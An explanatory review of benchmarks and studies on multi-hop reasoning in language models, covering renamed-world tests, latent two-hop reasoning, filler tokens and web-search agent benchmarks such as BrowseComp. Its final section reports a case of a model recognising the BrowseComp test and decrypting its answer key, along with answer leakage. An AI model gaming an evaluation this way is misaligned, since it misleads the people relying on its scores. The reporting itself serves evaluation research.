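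Gong and colleagues describe the benchmark as resistant to memorization but leave testing this claim to future work. A model can't have memorized a world generated on the day of the test. However, the article and question templates are public, so a developer could teach a model the format by training it on thousands of other worlds.

### The same question in two worlds

An invented world also removes knowledge that people use when they reason. Someone looking for information on Brussels knows that Ghent is in Belgium and that Ghent's page is a sensible place to look. If a model fails in an invented world, the chain may have been too hard, or the model may have lacked the background knowledge it usually relies on.

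Gu and colleagues designed SynthWorlds to separate these explanations by asking each question twice, once about real entities and once about renamed ones. They took a connected set of facts from Wikidata, gave every named entity a new name of the same kind, and shifted all the dates by the same amount. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, and because Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. A language model wrote documents about the renamed world, so it could not add facts it remembered. Another step then restored the real names to create the matching real-world documents.

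As a check, they told a language model that a renamed document described something real and asked it to guess what. They discarded every document it identified. The 1,200 question pairs use six shapes like MuSiQue's, with two to four hops. These are the F1 scores for two of the models:

| What the model gets | GPT-5-mini, real | GPT-5-mini, renamed | Gemini 2.0 Flash, real | Gemini 2.0 Flash, renamed |
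|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 19.4 | 0.6 |
| Ten documents, including all the supporting ones | 88.1 | 90.1 | 75.4 | 80.3 |
| Results of one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 37.3 | 17.2 |
| Results of repeated searches | 54.3 | 38.1 | 46.8 | 38.3 |

The first row shows that the renamed questions can't be answered from memory. In the second row, GPT-5-mini scored 90 on the renamed questions, so the 22 points it could get from memory added nothing to its score on the real ones. Subtracting closed-book scores would have given the wrong answer here. Gu and colleagues also tested two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which scored nine to ten points higher on the renamed version. They think remembered facts can distract a model from the text. The result also fits REALHOP, where invented names and split relations lowered the 2026 models' accuracy by only two points.

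Recall matters much more when the model has to search. After one search, GPT-5-mini scored 25 points higher on real questions than on renamed ones, a larger gap than with no documents. Part of the gap comes from the search itself, which found 56% of the supporting documents among its top five results for real questions and 45% for renamed ones. When a document is missing, a model can also supply the facts from memory, but only for real questions. Repeated searches narrowed the gap to 16 points for GPT-5-mini and to 9 for Gemini.

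A second task, in which models had to click links to get from one page to another, as in the Ghent example, supports the objection more directly. GPT-5-mini reached the target 52% of the time in the real world and 31% in the renamed one, even though it could read the full text of each page. In 35% of its steps in the real world, it mentioned something in its written reasoning that it had not seen on any page, because it was using background knowledge to plan its route, as a person would.

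The objection therefore holds for tests that involve searching, where a low score in an invented world partly reflects missing background knowledge. It doesn't hold for SynthWorlds' reading test, where the models did at least as well without that knowledge. But that test makes background knowledge less necessary, because its documents state facts plainly and renaming leaves general knowledge intact, such as that hospitals have doctors. An ordinary article may not explain who someone is or where a place lies, and a model that has lost that knowledge could struggle to follow the text even when given every document.

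## Can models link facts without writing out the steps?

To answer "Who succeeded the first president of Namibia?" from memory, a model can write down that the first president was Sam Nujoma, then who succeeded him. If the prompt allows only the answer, the model has to make any link through Nujoma internally. Researchers call this latent reasoning, and the written version a chain of thought. Latent reasoning is much harder to test, because the answer alone doesn't show whether the model went through Nujoma or linked the question directly to the answer.

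### The compositionality gap

The usual measure of how well a model combines facts is the compositionality gap. It covers only the questions whose separate parts the model answers correctly, and gives the share of these that it gets wrong as a whole:

gap = 1 − (all parts and the whole right) / (all parts right)

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 two-hop questions, along with each hop as a separate question:

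| | Whole question right | Whole question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts right | 300 | 200 |
| At least one part wrong | 50 | 450 |

The gap is 200/500, or 40%, while the model's overall accuracy is 35%. The 50 questions in the bottom left don't count toward the gap and are probably lucky guesses or shortcuts. If the model learned more facts, so that it knew the parts of 800 questions and answered 480 of them correctly, its accuracy would rise to at least 48%, but the gap would still be 40%.

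Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap as a measure in 2022 and, according to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), found a significant gap in several models of the time. Writing out the steps narrows the gap, which shrank from about 40% to about 18% on Omanic's four-hop questions.

Models can fail to link facts without writing out the steps partly because they pass text through a fixed stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3 8B, and each layer works on the results of the one below. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" directly, a model has to find John Lennon in one layer and look up his wife in a later one. If the fact about Yoko Ono is stored only in the earlier layers, the model has already passed it. If the model writes "John Lennon" first, those words enter at the bottom of the stack, so the second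 lookup can use every layer.

The gap can also look too small if a model sometimes succeeds by linking the first entity directly to the answer. If 100 of the 300 successes in the example above came from such links, leaving out those questions would raise the gap from 40% to 50%, because 200 of the remaining 400 are wrong.

### Removing the direct links

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test called SOCRATES to exclude such successes. One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended route goes through 1984 to the United States. But Johansson is American, so her name and the country appear together in countless documents, and the United States is a good guess for many questions about countries anyway. They removed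 shortcuts in several stages:

1. They chose pairs of well-known facts that people rarely combine in writing. They left out cases where the name gives away the bridge, such as the country of the University of Washington.
2. They discarded every question whose first entity and answer appear in the same document anywhere in a collection of 4.8 billion documents. This collection stands in for the models' training data, which is mostly secret.
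3. They asked each model the question with the first entity missing ("In the year the person was born...") and again with the whole first hop missing. If the model still answered correctly, they didn't count its success on the full question.
4. They excluded responses that listed several answers or wrote out the bridge.

About 100,000 candidate questions shrank to 7,232. Their score, latent composability, is the share of whole questions a model answers correctly when it knows both parts, so it is 100% minus the gap on the questions that remain. These are the figures for the two best of the 41 models:

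| Bridge entity | Questions in the set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The bottom row is weak evidence about latent reasoning in general, because 96% of the questions use a year as the bridge. In fact, 62% of the questions ask who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year someone was born. The second filter caused this imbalance by removing many questions that use a country as the bridge, since a person or university often appears in the same document as a fact about their country. The country scores are therefore based on at most 166 questions, but they are too high for the small sample to explain.

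Yang and colleagues suggest that models do better when the bridge is a country because training text more often presents facts about countries together. They could also read out the bridge from the internal states of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, more often when it was a country than when it was a year.

GPT-4o scored 92.8% on the same test when it wrote out its steps, and its score stayed high for every type of bridge. It got almost no questions right without writing that it then got wrong with writing. Failing SOCRATES without written steps is therefore very little evidence of what a model can do when it is allowed to write. Success is much better evidence that a model can link the facts, because the filters have removed the most likely ways to reach the answer without linking them.

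The threefold drop mentioned earlier comes from this study, in which models scored about three times as high on an unfiltered comparison set with the same mix of questions as they did after researchers removed direct links. Yang and colleagues also checked the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues had used, such as one about the calling code of a person's country. For 85.3% of them, the person and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a public training collection. A shared document doesn't prove that a model used the direct link, but the model could have used it to answer correctly.

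### Teaching a model new facts

A filter can miss a document, so Balesni and colleagues taught models invented facts that no existing document contained. In one story, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The test question is where Russ's spouse was born.

The experiment used 693 pairs of linked facts. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both directly and step by step, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts, each in 30 wordings. Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all learned the separate facts and did well on the 243 held-out questions when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer directly, they did no better than chance.

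Balesni and colleagues tested whether the failure came from facts being stored in the wrong order across the model's layers. If each fact were stored at a random depth, the two would be in the right order about half the time, which should give an accuracy of around 50%. The researchers forced the right order by training Llama's lower layers on the first facts and its higher layers on the second, but this made almost no difference. Rewarding the model for representing the bridge internally didn't help either.

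The outcome changed when they altered how the model had learned the facts:

| Source of the two facts | Accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, supplied in the prompt | Above chance |
| First invented, second real | About 20% |

The second row is weak evidence of linking, since the model can learn a direct link from Russ to Showing from a document that contains both facts. The last row is much stronger evidence. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that, for example, an invented woman's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. The answer, Martin Odersky, depends on a real fact the model already knew. No earlier text could have linked the woman to Odersky.

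The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so its 20% score is roughly a third of the most it could have scored by linking facts it knew. The compositionality gap is therefore still around 70%, but the correct answers are hard to explain unless the model linked the facts without writing out the steps.

### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Balesni and colleagues suspected that a model learns a new fact in a form that lets it output the bridge entity but not use it to look up a second fact. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found evidence for this by teaching three models changed facts about real people, such as that someone is now a citizen of Japan. The models repeated the new facts almost perfectly, but when asked for the head of state of the person's country, they often named the previous country's head of state or just answered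 "Japan".

Shi then replaced the model's internal state at the bridge, the words "the country she is a citizen of", with the state the original model has when it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence. This change alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. The second hop had been working but receiving the wrong input.

Shi's remedy was to add this target to the training, so that the description of the new country produces nearly the same internal state as its name. The training included no two-hop questions. These are the scores on 213 two-hop questions where the changed fact is the first hop:

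| Model | Original facts, before any change | New facts, ordinary training | New facts, Shi's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 30% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 30% | 63% |

Direct links can't explain these successes, because they lead to the old head of state, as in the earlier example with Nelson Mandela.

This repair works on the first hop. A problem with the second hop may explain why two invented facts did not combine at all. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small eight-layer models from scratch on 40,000 artificial facts about numbered entities, so they knew everything the models had seen. The training data contained every fact on its own. It also contained many two-hop questions, but these used only 95% of the facts, and the rest never appeared in combination. The researchers then tested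 new combinations. They also tried a looped design, which runs each input through the same layers twice:

| First fact used in combinations during training | Second fact used in combinations during training | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| No | Yes | Improved late in training | 97% |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% |

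Even when the ordinary model failed, its lower layers found the bridge entity, but its upper layers couldn't use it to look up the next fact. When the model learns a fact on its own, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into output, so training doesn't teach the upper layers to look up facts about an entity. In the looped design, the second pass uses the same layers that learned the fact, so the model can do the second lookup.

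Balesni and colleagues' results fit this pattern. A real second fact, such as who created Scala, probably appeared in many combinations during the model's original training, while an invented one appeared in none. But results from an eight-layer model trained on numbered entities don't prove that GPT-4o fails for the same reason, and GPT-4o's layers are not open to inspection.

### Longer chains and filler tokens

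Larger models have improved at linking facts they learned in ordinary training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) credits Greenblatt with showing that some recent commercial models do better on multi-hop questions when the prompt includes filler tokens. Filler tokens are text with no content, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, placed between the question and the answer.

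Greenblatt's tests, published in January 2026, join unrelated facts through numbers. One question asks for the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. A three-hop question asks on which day of the month the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1900 plus the atomic number of lanthanum was born. Lanthanum is number 57, the 1957 winner was Albert Camus, and he was born on 7 November. Few documents are likely to connect lanthanum with Camus's birthday, and always giving the most common answer scores below 5%. The models had to answer immediately:

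| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly. All the models were at or near chance on four hops. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that switches off its reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround and marked an answer wrong if the response included any reasoning. There is a small chance that hidden reasoning still raised the scores.

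Accuracy falls faster with extra hops than a constant error rate per hop would suggest. If Gemini 3 Pro's 60% on two-hop questions came from two independent steps, each would succeed about 77% of the time, and three-hop accuracy should be 46% instead of 34%. Both scores count all questions, including those that rely on a fact the model didn't know, so they can't be converted directly into a compositionality gap.

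Recalling the facts seems to be much of the difficulty. Claude Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52% when the questions were about better-known facts. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 received a table of all the possible answers for each hop, so it had to link entries without recalling anything. When the prompt repeated the tables and the question, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions.

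Brauer and colleagues found that filler also helps openly available models. On questions such as naming the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, filler raised accuracy from 61% to 70% for DeepSeek V3 and from 69% to 75% for Kimi K2. On chains of equations, where each value depends on the one before, DeepSeek V3 rose from 31% to 61%. The reasoning model Kimi K2.5, with its written reasoning suppressed, rose from 31% to 46%. Filler placed before the question had no effect, and a large Qwen model improved only slightly on the letter questions and not at all on sums.

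Filler tokens give a model more positions at which to compute before it answers, but not more layers. The model can therefore do more work in parallel, such as recalling two facts to add together, but each chain of dependent steps must still fit into one pass through the layers. Writing out the steps removes that limit because each written token starts a new pass that can build on the previous one.

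### Reading the bridge inside the model

If a model links two facts internally, some trace of the bridge should appear on the way. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, searched for it in six models with questions like the one about *Imagine*. They took the model's internal state at the word "Imagine", inserted it into an unrelated prompt that asks for a description, and checked whether the model described John Lennon. They did the same at the end of the question to look for Yoko Ono. The layer figures give the average layer at which each name first appeared:

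| Model | Answer to the question | Bridge found | Layer | Final answer found | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, 40 layers | Right | 49% | 7.7 | 71% | 16.9 |
| Llama 2 13B, 40 layers | Wrong | 48% | 7.4 | 33% | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, 80 layers | Right | 63% | 27.1 | 86% | 30.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, 80 layers | Wrong | 57% | 29.2 | 50% | 35.9 |

The bridge entity appears before the answer, as expected if the model works through the hops in order. But in Llama 2 13B, the bridge entity was just as easy to find when the model answered incorrectly, so finding it doesn't show that the model used it. In these cases, the model could recall both facts separately but failed at the second hop.

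Biran and colleagues argue that the second hop often starts too late, in layers that no longer contain the needed fact. To test this, they copied an internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one and continued the computation from there, which gave the model more layers to work with. This corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. That figure is an upper limit, because they tried many pairs of layers for each question and counted the question as corrected if any pair gave the right answer, and there is no way to know which pair to choose without already knowing the answer.

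On longer chains, the answer can become readable before the bridge. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same technique on MQuAKE questions with two to four hops. On two-hop questions, the bridge came first, as before. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer was readable at the end of the question from, on average, layer 4.2, while the first bridge was readable at the name of the starting entity only from layer 5.6. A model can't use a bridge that it hasn't found yet, so at least the early signs of the answer must come from something other than the bridge.

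Liu and colleagues describe this as something like intuition: the wording of the question calls up a likely answer before the model has worked through the chain. It could equally be called a shortcut, because they didn't remove questions whose first entity and answer appear together in training text, though they did keep only questions whose parts the model also answered correctly. Disturbing the early signals for a likely answer changed the answers of the weaker model, GPT-J, much more than those of Llama 3 8B, so the stronger model seems to depend on them less. Balesni and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found both a true two-hop route and a shortcut route in the same model.

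Changing the intermediate value gives better evidence than reading it. Brauer and colleagues used sums such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. They copied the model's stored states for the filler dots after one question into another question with the same number but a different person. With 100 dots, the model switched to the first question's answer 13% of the time. That answer also rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers, so the dots carried a fact that the model used.

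They also read the intermediate values from the dots in 82% to 94% of cases, without giving their program the right answers. When DeepSeek V3 got the sum of two facts wrong, both facts were usually readable but the sum was missing, so the compositionality gap was visible inside the model.

### How late the skill appears in training

Yang and colleagues followed OLMo 7B, an open model, through 557 saved stages of its training. Because its training text is fully public, they could be sure that the first entity and the answer never appeared together in it. The model knew both separate facts at some stage for 110 questions. It answered 13 of the full questions correctly at some point, and for 12 of these it learned the separate facts first. This is the order one would expect if the model were really linking the facts, but it occurred for few of the questions.

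Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested 64 models trained from scratch on an even simpler task that requires no stored knowledge. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, then introduces three more, each born in the same year as one of the first three. For example, given that Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann, a model has to complete "Bob was born in the year of". Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy.

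Every model scored at least 99% when asked for a birth year stated directly in the text. On the two-hop version, the largest standard models, which have 8 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens of text, scored about 50%. All the others stayed within five points of guessing. If a model guesses among the three years whenever it can't make the link, a score of 50% means it made the link about a quarter of the time. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the largest models' advantage over guessing.

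These models had been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions or to reason. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple two-hop examples to the training text early on, because later training tends to improve existing skills rather than add missing ones. Longer chains are likely to need far more examples. Pan and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which the training data needed to learn latent reasoning grew exponentially with the number of hops.

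## What do web-search questions with many conditions measure?

A model that answers from memory, without writing out intermediate steps, has to complete every hop in one pass through its layers. A search agent is a language model that sends its own queries to a search engine, reads the results, writes down what it finds and decides when to stop, so it can spread the hops over many steps. To challenge these agents, benchmark makers have returned to intersection questions, often with far more than two conditions.

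Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Fact, Fetch, and Reason*, introduced FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that each take 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles to answer. They first had a language model write the questions, but it made up more than 30% of them, so they hired people instead. About 36% of the final questions combine several conditions, such as one asking for the airport near the intersection of two highways, US-52 and I-95.

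Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, answered 40.8% of the questions with no documents and 47.4% with the four articles that best matched the question's words. It reached 66% when it searched in several rounds, and 72.9% when it received every article it needed. About 80% of the errors it still made with every article were on questions with arithmetic, tables or a final conversion step, so it seldom failed because it had to check several conditions. Finding the articles was harder, since the four matched articles included only 15% of those it needed.

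### Hard to find, easy to check

OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025) contains questions built by starting from an answer and adding conditions until the answer was hard to find but easy to check. For example, checking a named person against six conditions takes about six lookups, while finding that person can mean sifting through thousands of candidates. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes BrowseComp as 1,266 questions that are deliberately difficult for both people and language models, with short answers that are simple to score.

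Two successors show how question writers can check difficulty. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a set of 300 questions about Korea, requires at least four steps or conditions per question, and 160 of the questions are chains rather than intersections. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) rejects a question if the answer appears in the first three pages of search results for it, or if any of three people solves it within 30 minutes. To qualify as question writers, people had to solve only two of ten BrowseComp questions, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up.

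Checking that an answer is unique is much harder than checking that it meets every condition. Writing a question from a known answer guarantees that the answer fits, but someone else may fit too. For *LiveBrowseComp*, several language models suggest rival answers, and people check whether any of them also fits. This can reveal a second answer but can't rule one out, because the models may all miss it. An agent that gives a valid answer they missed gets no credit.

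Scores on BrowseComp have risen quickly:

| System | Year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2025 | 49.7 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 2025 | 51.5 |
| ChatGPT agent | 2025 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 84.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5, one agent | 2026 | 88.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 91.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 91.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5, several agents | 2026 | 93.3 |

The 2025 figures come from Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a page that collects published results. The figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos 5 come from R&D World (2026), and the one for Kimi K3 comes from *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The software company Vellum repeats OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra.

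These scores measure a model together with its search tools, so they can change while the model stays the same. Running several agents instead of one added five points for Claude Mythos 5. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, compares search providers and search budgets on BrowseComp. Its best result in August 2026 was 89.0, for Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search and a budget of 25 turns. Small models have also caught up with the leading products of 2025. Deng and colleagues report 53.2 for Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, and 74.4 after they trained it on examples of successful searches.

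### The cheapest route through four conditions

Take an invented question: which novelist was born in a port town, published a first novel in the 1990s, trained as a vet, and once left a manuscript on a night ferry? Suppose that every novelist has a biography page with the first three facts, and that the ferry story appears only in interviews. The cost of answering depends on which condition the agent searches first:

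| First search | Novelists who fit | Lookups needed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Born in a port town | 4,000 | More than 4,000 |
| First novel in the 1990s | 3,000 | More than 3,000 |
| Trained as a vet | 40 | 41 |
| Left a manuscript on a ferry | 3 | 4 |

The best approach is to search for the ferry story, which returns three names, and then open their biographies. If just one of the three trained as a vet, that person is the answer, and the conditions about the port town and the 1990s only confirm it.

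Deng and colleagues put this into a formula. Let C be the set of conditions in a question, and let Ans(P) be everything that meets all the conditions in some part P of C. P is identifying if Ans(P) contains only the right answer. For a solver that relies only on evidence it retrieves, the number of searches needed is at least

min over identifying P of max{ M(P), dep(P) }

M(P) is the smallest number of retrievals that can confirm the conditions in P, ignoring order. dep(P) is the length of the longest chain of searches in which each search needs a name or value found by the previous one. In the invented question, the ferry and the vet training together are enough to identify the person. Confirming them takes one interview and one biography, so M is 2. The agent can open the biography only after the interview supplies the name, so dep is also 2, and a lucky agent needs only two lookups.

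Adding a fifth condition, for example that the novelist plays the cello, leaves dep at 2. It adds one more thing to check, but no extra lookup if the biography mentions it. In a four-hop chain with no shortcut, dep is 4. Adding conditions can therefore make a question much longer without making any hop depend on more than one earlier result.

The question can still be hard. The formula shows that a short route exists, but an agent can't know in advance which condition is rarest, and the rarest one may be the hardest to search for. If the question says only that the novelist "lost some work during a crossing", the first search may return nothing useful, and the agent has to try other wordings or work through the 40 vets. Such a question therefore largely tests whether an agent searches well, keeps going after failures, and checks its candidates before answering.

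### Formulas for writing questions in bulk

Developers also need large numbers of these questions to train agents, and some define the structure of a question mathematically before a program writes it. Xia, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research*, introduced InfoSeek, which has generated more than 50,000 questions. They distinguish a set of constraints (an intersection question), a chain, and a hierarchy of constraints, which puts sub-questions inside an intersection:

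H(x) = S(c₁) ∩ … ∩ S(cₖ) ∩ H(y₁) ∩ … ∩ H(yₘ)

S(c) is the set of things that meet condition c, and each y is a sub-question with its own conditions. The paper's example of a plain set of conditions combines a 1938 PhD from Princeton, birth in London and a degree from Cambridge, which gives Alan Turing. Replacing "born in London" with "born in the city that hosted the 1948 Olympics" would turn it into a hierarchy. The printed formula lacks a step, because the sub-question's answer is a city, which can't overlap with a set of people. A relation such as "born in" has to turn the city into the set of people born there.

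Tao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *WebShaper*, include that step. They write R(V) for everything that has relation R to some member of the set V. Besides intersection, they use union, for uncertain clues such as a player active in 2004 or 2005, and recursion, which replaces a known set with the answer to another question:

T = R₁(T₁) ∩ R₂(T₂) ∩ … ∩ Rₖ(Tₖ)

Their main example asks for players born in the 90s who played in 2004–05 for an East German football team founded in 1966. The recorded answer lists players of Berliner FC Dynamo. Although the question's structure is exact, its clues don't single out one team, because 1. FC Union Berlin was also founded in 1966. The birth condition also adds nothing, since the formula accepts birth years from 1900 to 1999, which excludes nobody who played in 2004. A literal reading of "the 90s" would leave only players aged 15 or under.

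Xia and colleagues call these two faults underdetermined and overdetermined questions. To prevent the second, they require that no condition's set of candidates contain another's, as QAMPARI does. This isn't enough with three or more conditions, because two of them together can determine the answer and make a third redundant, like the port town in the invented question.

WebShaper aims to prevent a different shortcut. If a question has a long chain leading to the answer but also gives a known fact directly about the answer, a model can guess from that fact and ignore the chain. WebShaper's program therefore replaces each known fact at the edges of a question with a sub-question, layer by layer, so that no fact near the answer is stated outright.

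Deng and colleagues test each draft question on a strong search agent instead of relying on structure alone. Their program favors obscure answers, leaves out intermediate names, and blurs exact values, for example by turning 1863 into "the second half of the nineteenth century". If the agent succeeds with too few searches, the program revises the draft. Blurring a date makes a clue harder to search for but adds no hop, so the question becomes a better exercise in searching but not in chaining.

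### Fixing the document collection

On the live web, a wrong answer can come from a poor search engine or from poor reasoning, and the web itself changes between tests. BrowseComp-Plus replaces it with a fixed collection. Chen, Ma and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer and asked it to find a web page supporting each clue. It failed on 124 questions, and 137 more cited at least one page that the researchers could not download.
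2. Fourteen students checked the remaining 1,005 questions, spending more than 400 hours. They kept 830 for which the documents supported every clue.
3. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches, and the researchers collected up to 100 results from each as distractors.
4. After removing duplicates, they had 100,195 documents.

In the second step, some answers turned out not to be "easy to check". The students knew the answers and had to search for at least 20 minutes before giving up, but they couldn't verify 175 of them, most often because they couldn't find enough evidence. Those answers may still be right, but leaving the questions out probably makes BrowseComp-Plus somewhat easier than BrowseComp.

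With the collection fixed, the researchers could change the search method while keeping the model, or the reverse. They compared BM25, the word-matching method, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural one. The last two columns are for the neural method:

| Model (2025) | Score with BM25 | Score with neural search | Searches per question | Evidence found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 21.7 | 79.0% |
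| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 24.0 | 73.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 10.2 | 50.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 8.7 | 36.9% |

Better search alone added 14 to 21 points. The models also differ greatly when they use the same search method, and the two that searched more than twice as often as the others found far more of the evidence. More searching may not fully explain this, since stronger models probably also write better queries.

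A collection of 100,195 documents, about 120 per question, is tiny compared with the web. For this reason, *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) introduced BrowseComp-Wikipedia, which has tens of millions of Wikipedia documents to search and, according to *CORE* (2026), 232 questions. Another version uses a general web collection of 400 billion tokens and keeps a question only if a program, an agent and a person all confirm that the collection supports every hop.

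### What agents do in real runs

*LiteResearcher* (2026) describes a successful BrowseComp run in which the agent had to name an author from six biographical clues. The agent ruled out more than 20 candidates using the common clues, then turned to the rarest, a childhood nightmare, and reasoned that such a detail must come from an interview. A search for it led directly to the author, and the agent confirmed all six clues from six sources. The run took 35 searches and 47 page visits.

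One clue led to the author, and the other five served to reject wrong candidates and confirm the right one, as in the invented question. Most of the effort went into discovering that this easy route existed. The developers call this genuine multi-hop synthesis rather than a lookup. They chose this single run as an illustration.

Deng and colleagues ran the same agent on several public sets of training questions. On one, OpenSeeker, successful runs averaged 50.2 searches, but the right answer first appeared after only about 2.5 rounds, either in the retrieved text or in the model's own writing. A round can include several searches, and a name can appear in a long list without standing out. Still, most of the work came after the answer had appeared, and went into recognising it, checking it or following detours. In 20% of the successful runs, the model named the answer before any retrieved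 text contained it.

*LiveBrowseComp* examines how much agents rely on what they already know. It first tested models on BrowseComp without search tools, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was correct. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions this way and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 20.4%. With search, they reached similar scores of 73.0% and 69.8%, so search added 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek.

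They then used BrowseComp-Plus and removed every document that supported the right answer, leaving only distractors. The figures are again for four attempts:

| Model | No search | Search with the evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |

The benchmark's creators conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses. But a cautious agent would also lose points here if it reasonably dropped a guess it found no support for. The search logs are better evidence for the conclusion. More than half of each model's queries contained key information that had first appeared in its own reasoning rather than in a retrieved page. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

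Guessing and then checking is a sensible way to solve an intersection question, but it means that a BrowseComp score depends on both what a model already knows and how well it searches. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions that each require at least one fact from the previous 90 days, and it leaves out widely reported events. Every model scored below 2% on these questions without search, and with search the models scored roughly 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. People needed about as much effort on both sets, so the new questions are probably not much harder.

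Failed searches also cause most of the errors on questions with long chains. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that every model stayed below 35% accuracy on LakeQA's hand-written questions, mostly because the agents never found or opened the documents they needed. Accuracy fell sharply as the number of hops grew, but this drop may also come largely from failed searches, because missing a document early in a chain blocks every later step.

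### Answers on the open web

An agent with web access can also find the answer key. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* warns that papers, leaderboards and logs increasingly expose BrowseComp's questions and answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) also names blog posts and GitHub issues as sources, and reports cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. The LessWrong post *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* explains that some commercial sites turn search queries into permanent public pages, so one agent's guesses can appear in a later agent's search results.

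Leaked answers can have a small effect on scores. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected the model's best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73% after an improved detector found three more unintended solutions. For a team of agents, the detector flagged 11 problems, and the agents still solved eight of them when Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and ran the problems again. However, the detector can count only the leaks it recognises.

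*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured three levels of leakage on six sets of medical questions: results that point to the benchmark's own files, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that contain the question with its answer. On MedMCQA, an older set that many exam sites have copied, an agent could find the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. When it found the answer, it was right more than 95% of the time. Results that only pointed to the benchmark gave no consistent advantage.

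Leaks raised scores by an estimated 4% at most, assuming that questions with and without leaks are equally hard. Old exam questions have probably spread more widely than BrowseComp's. A fixed collection of documents stops an agent from finding leaked answers during the test, but the agent may already have read them in training.
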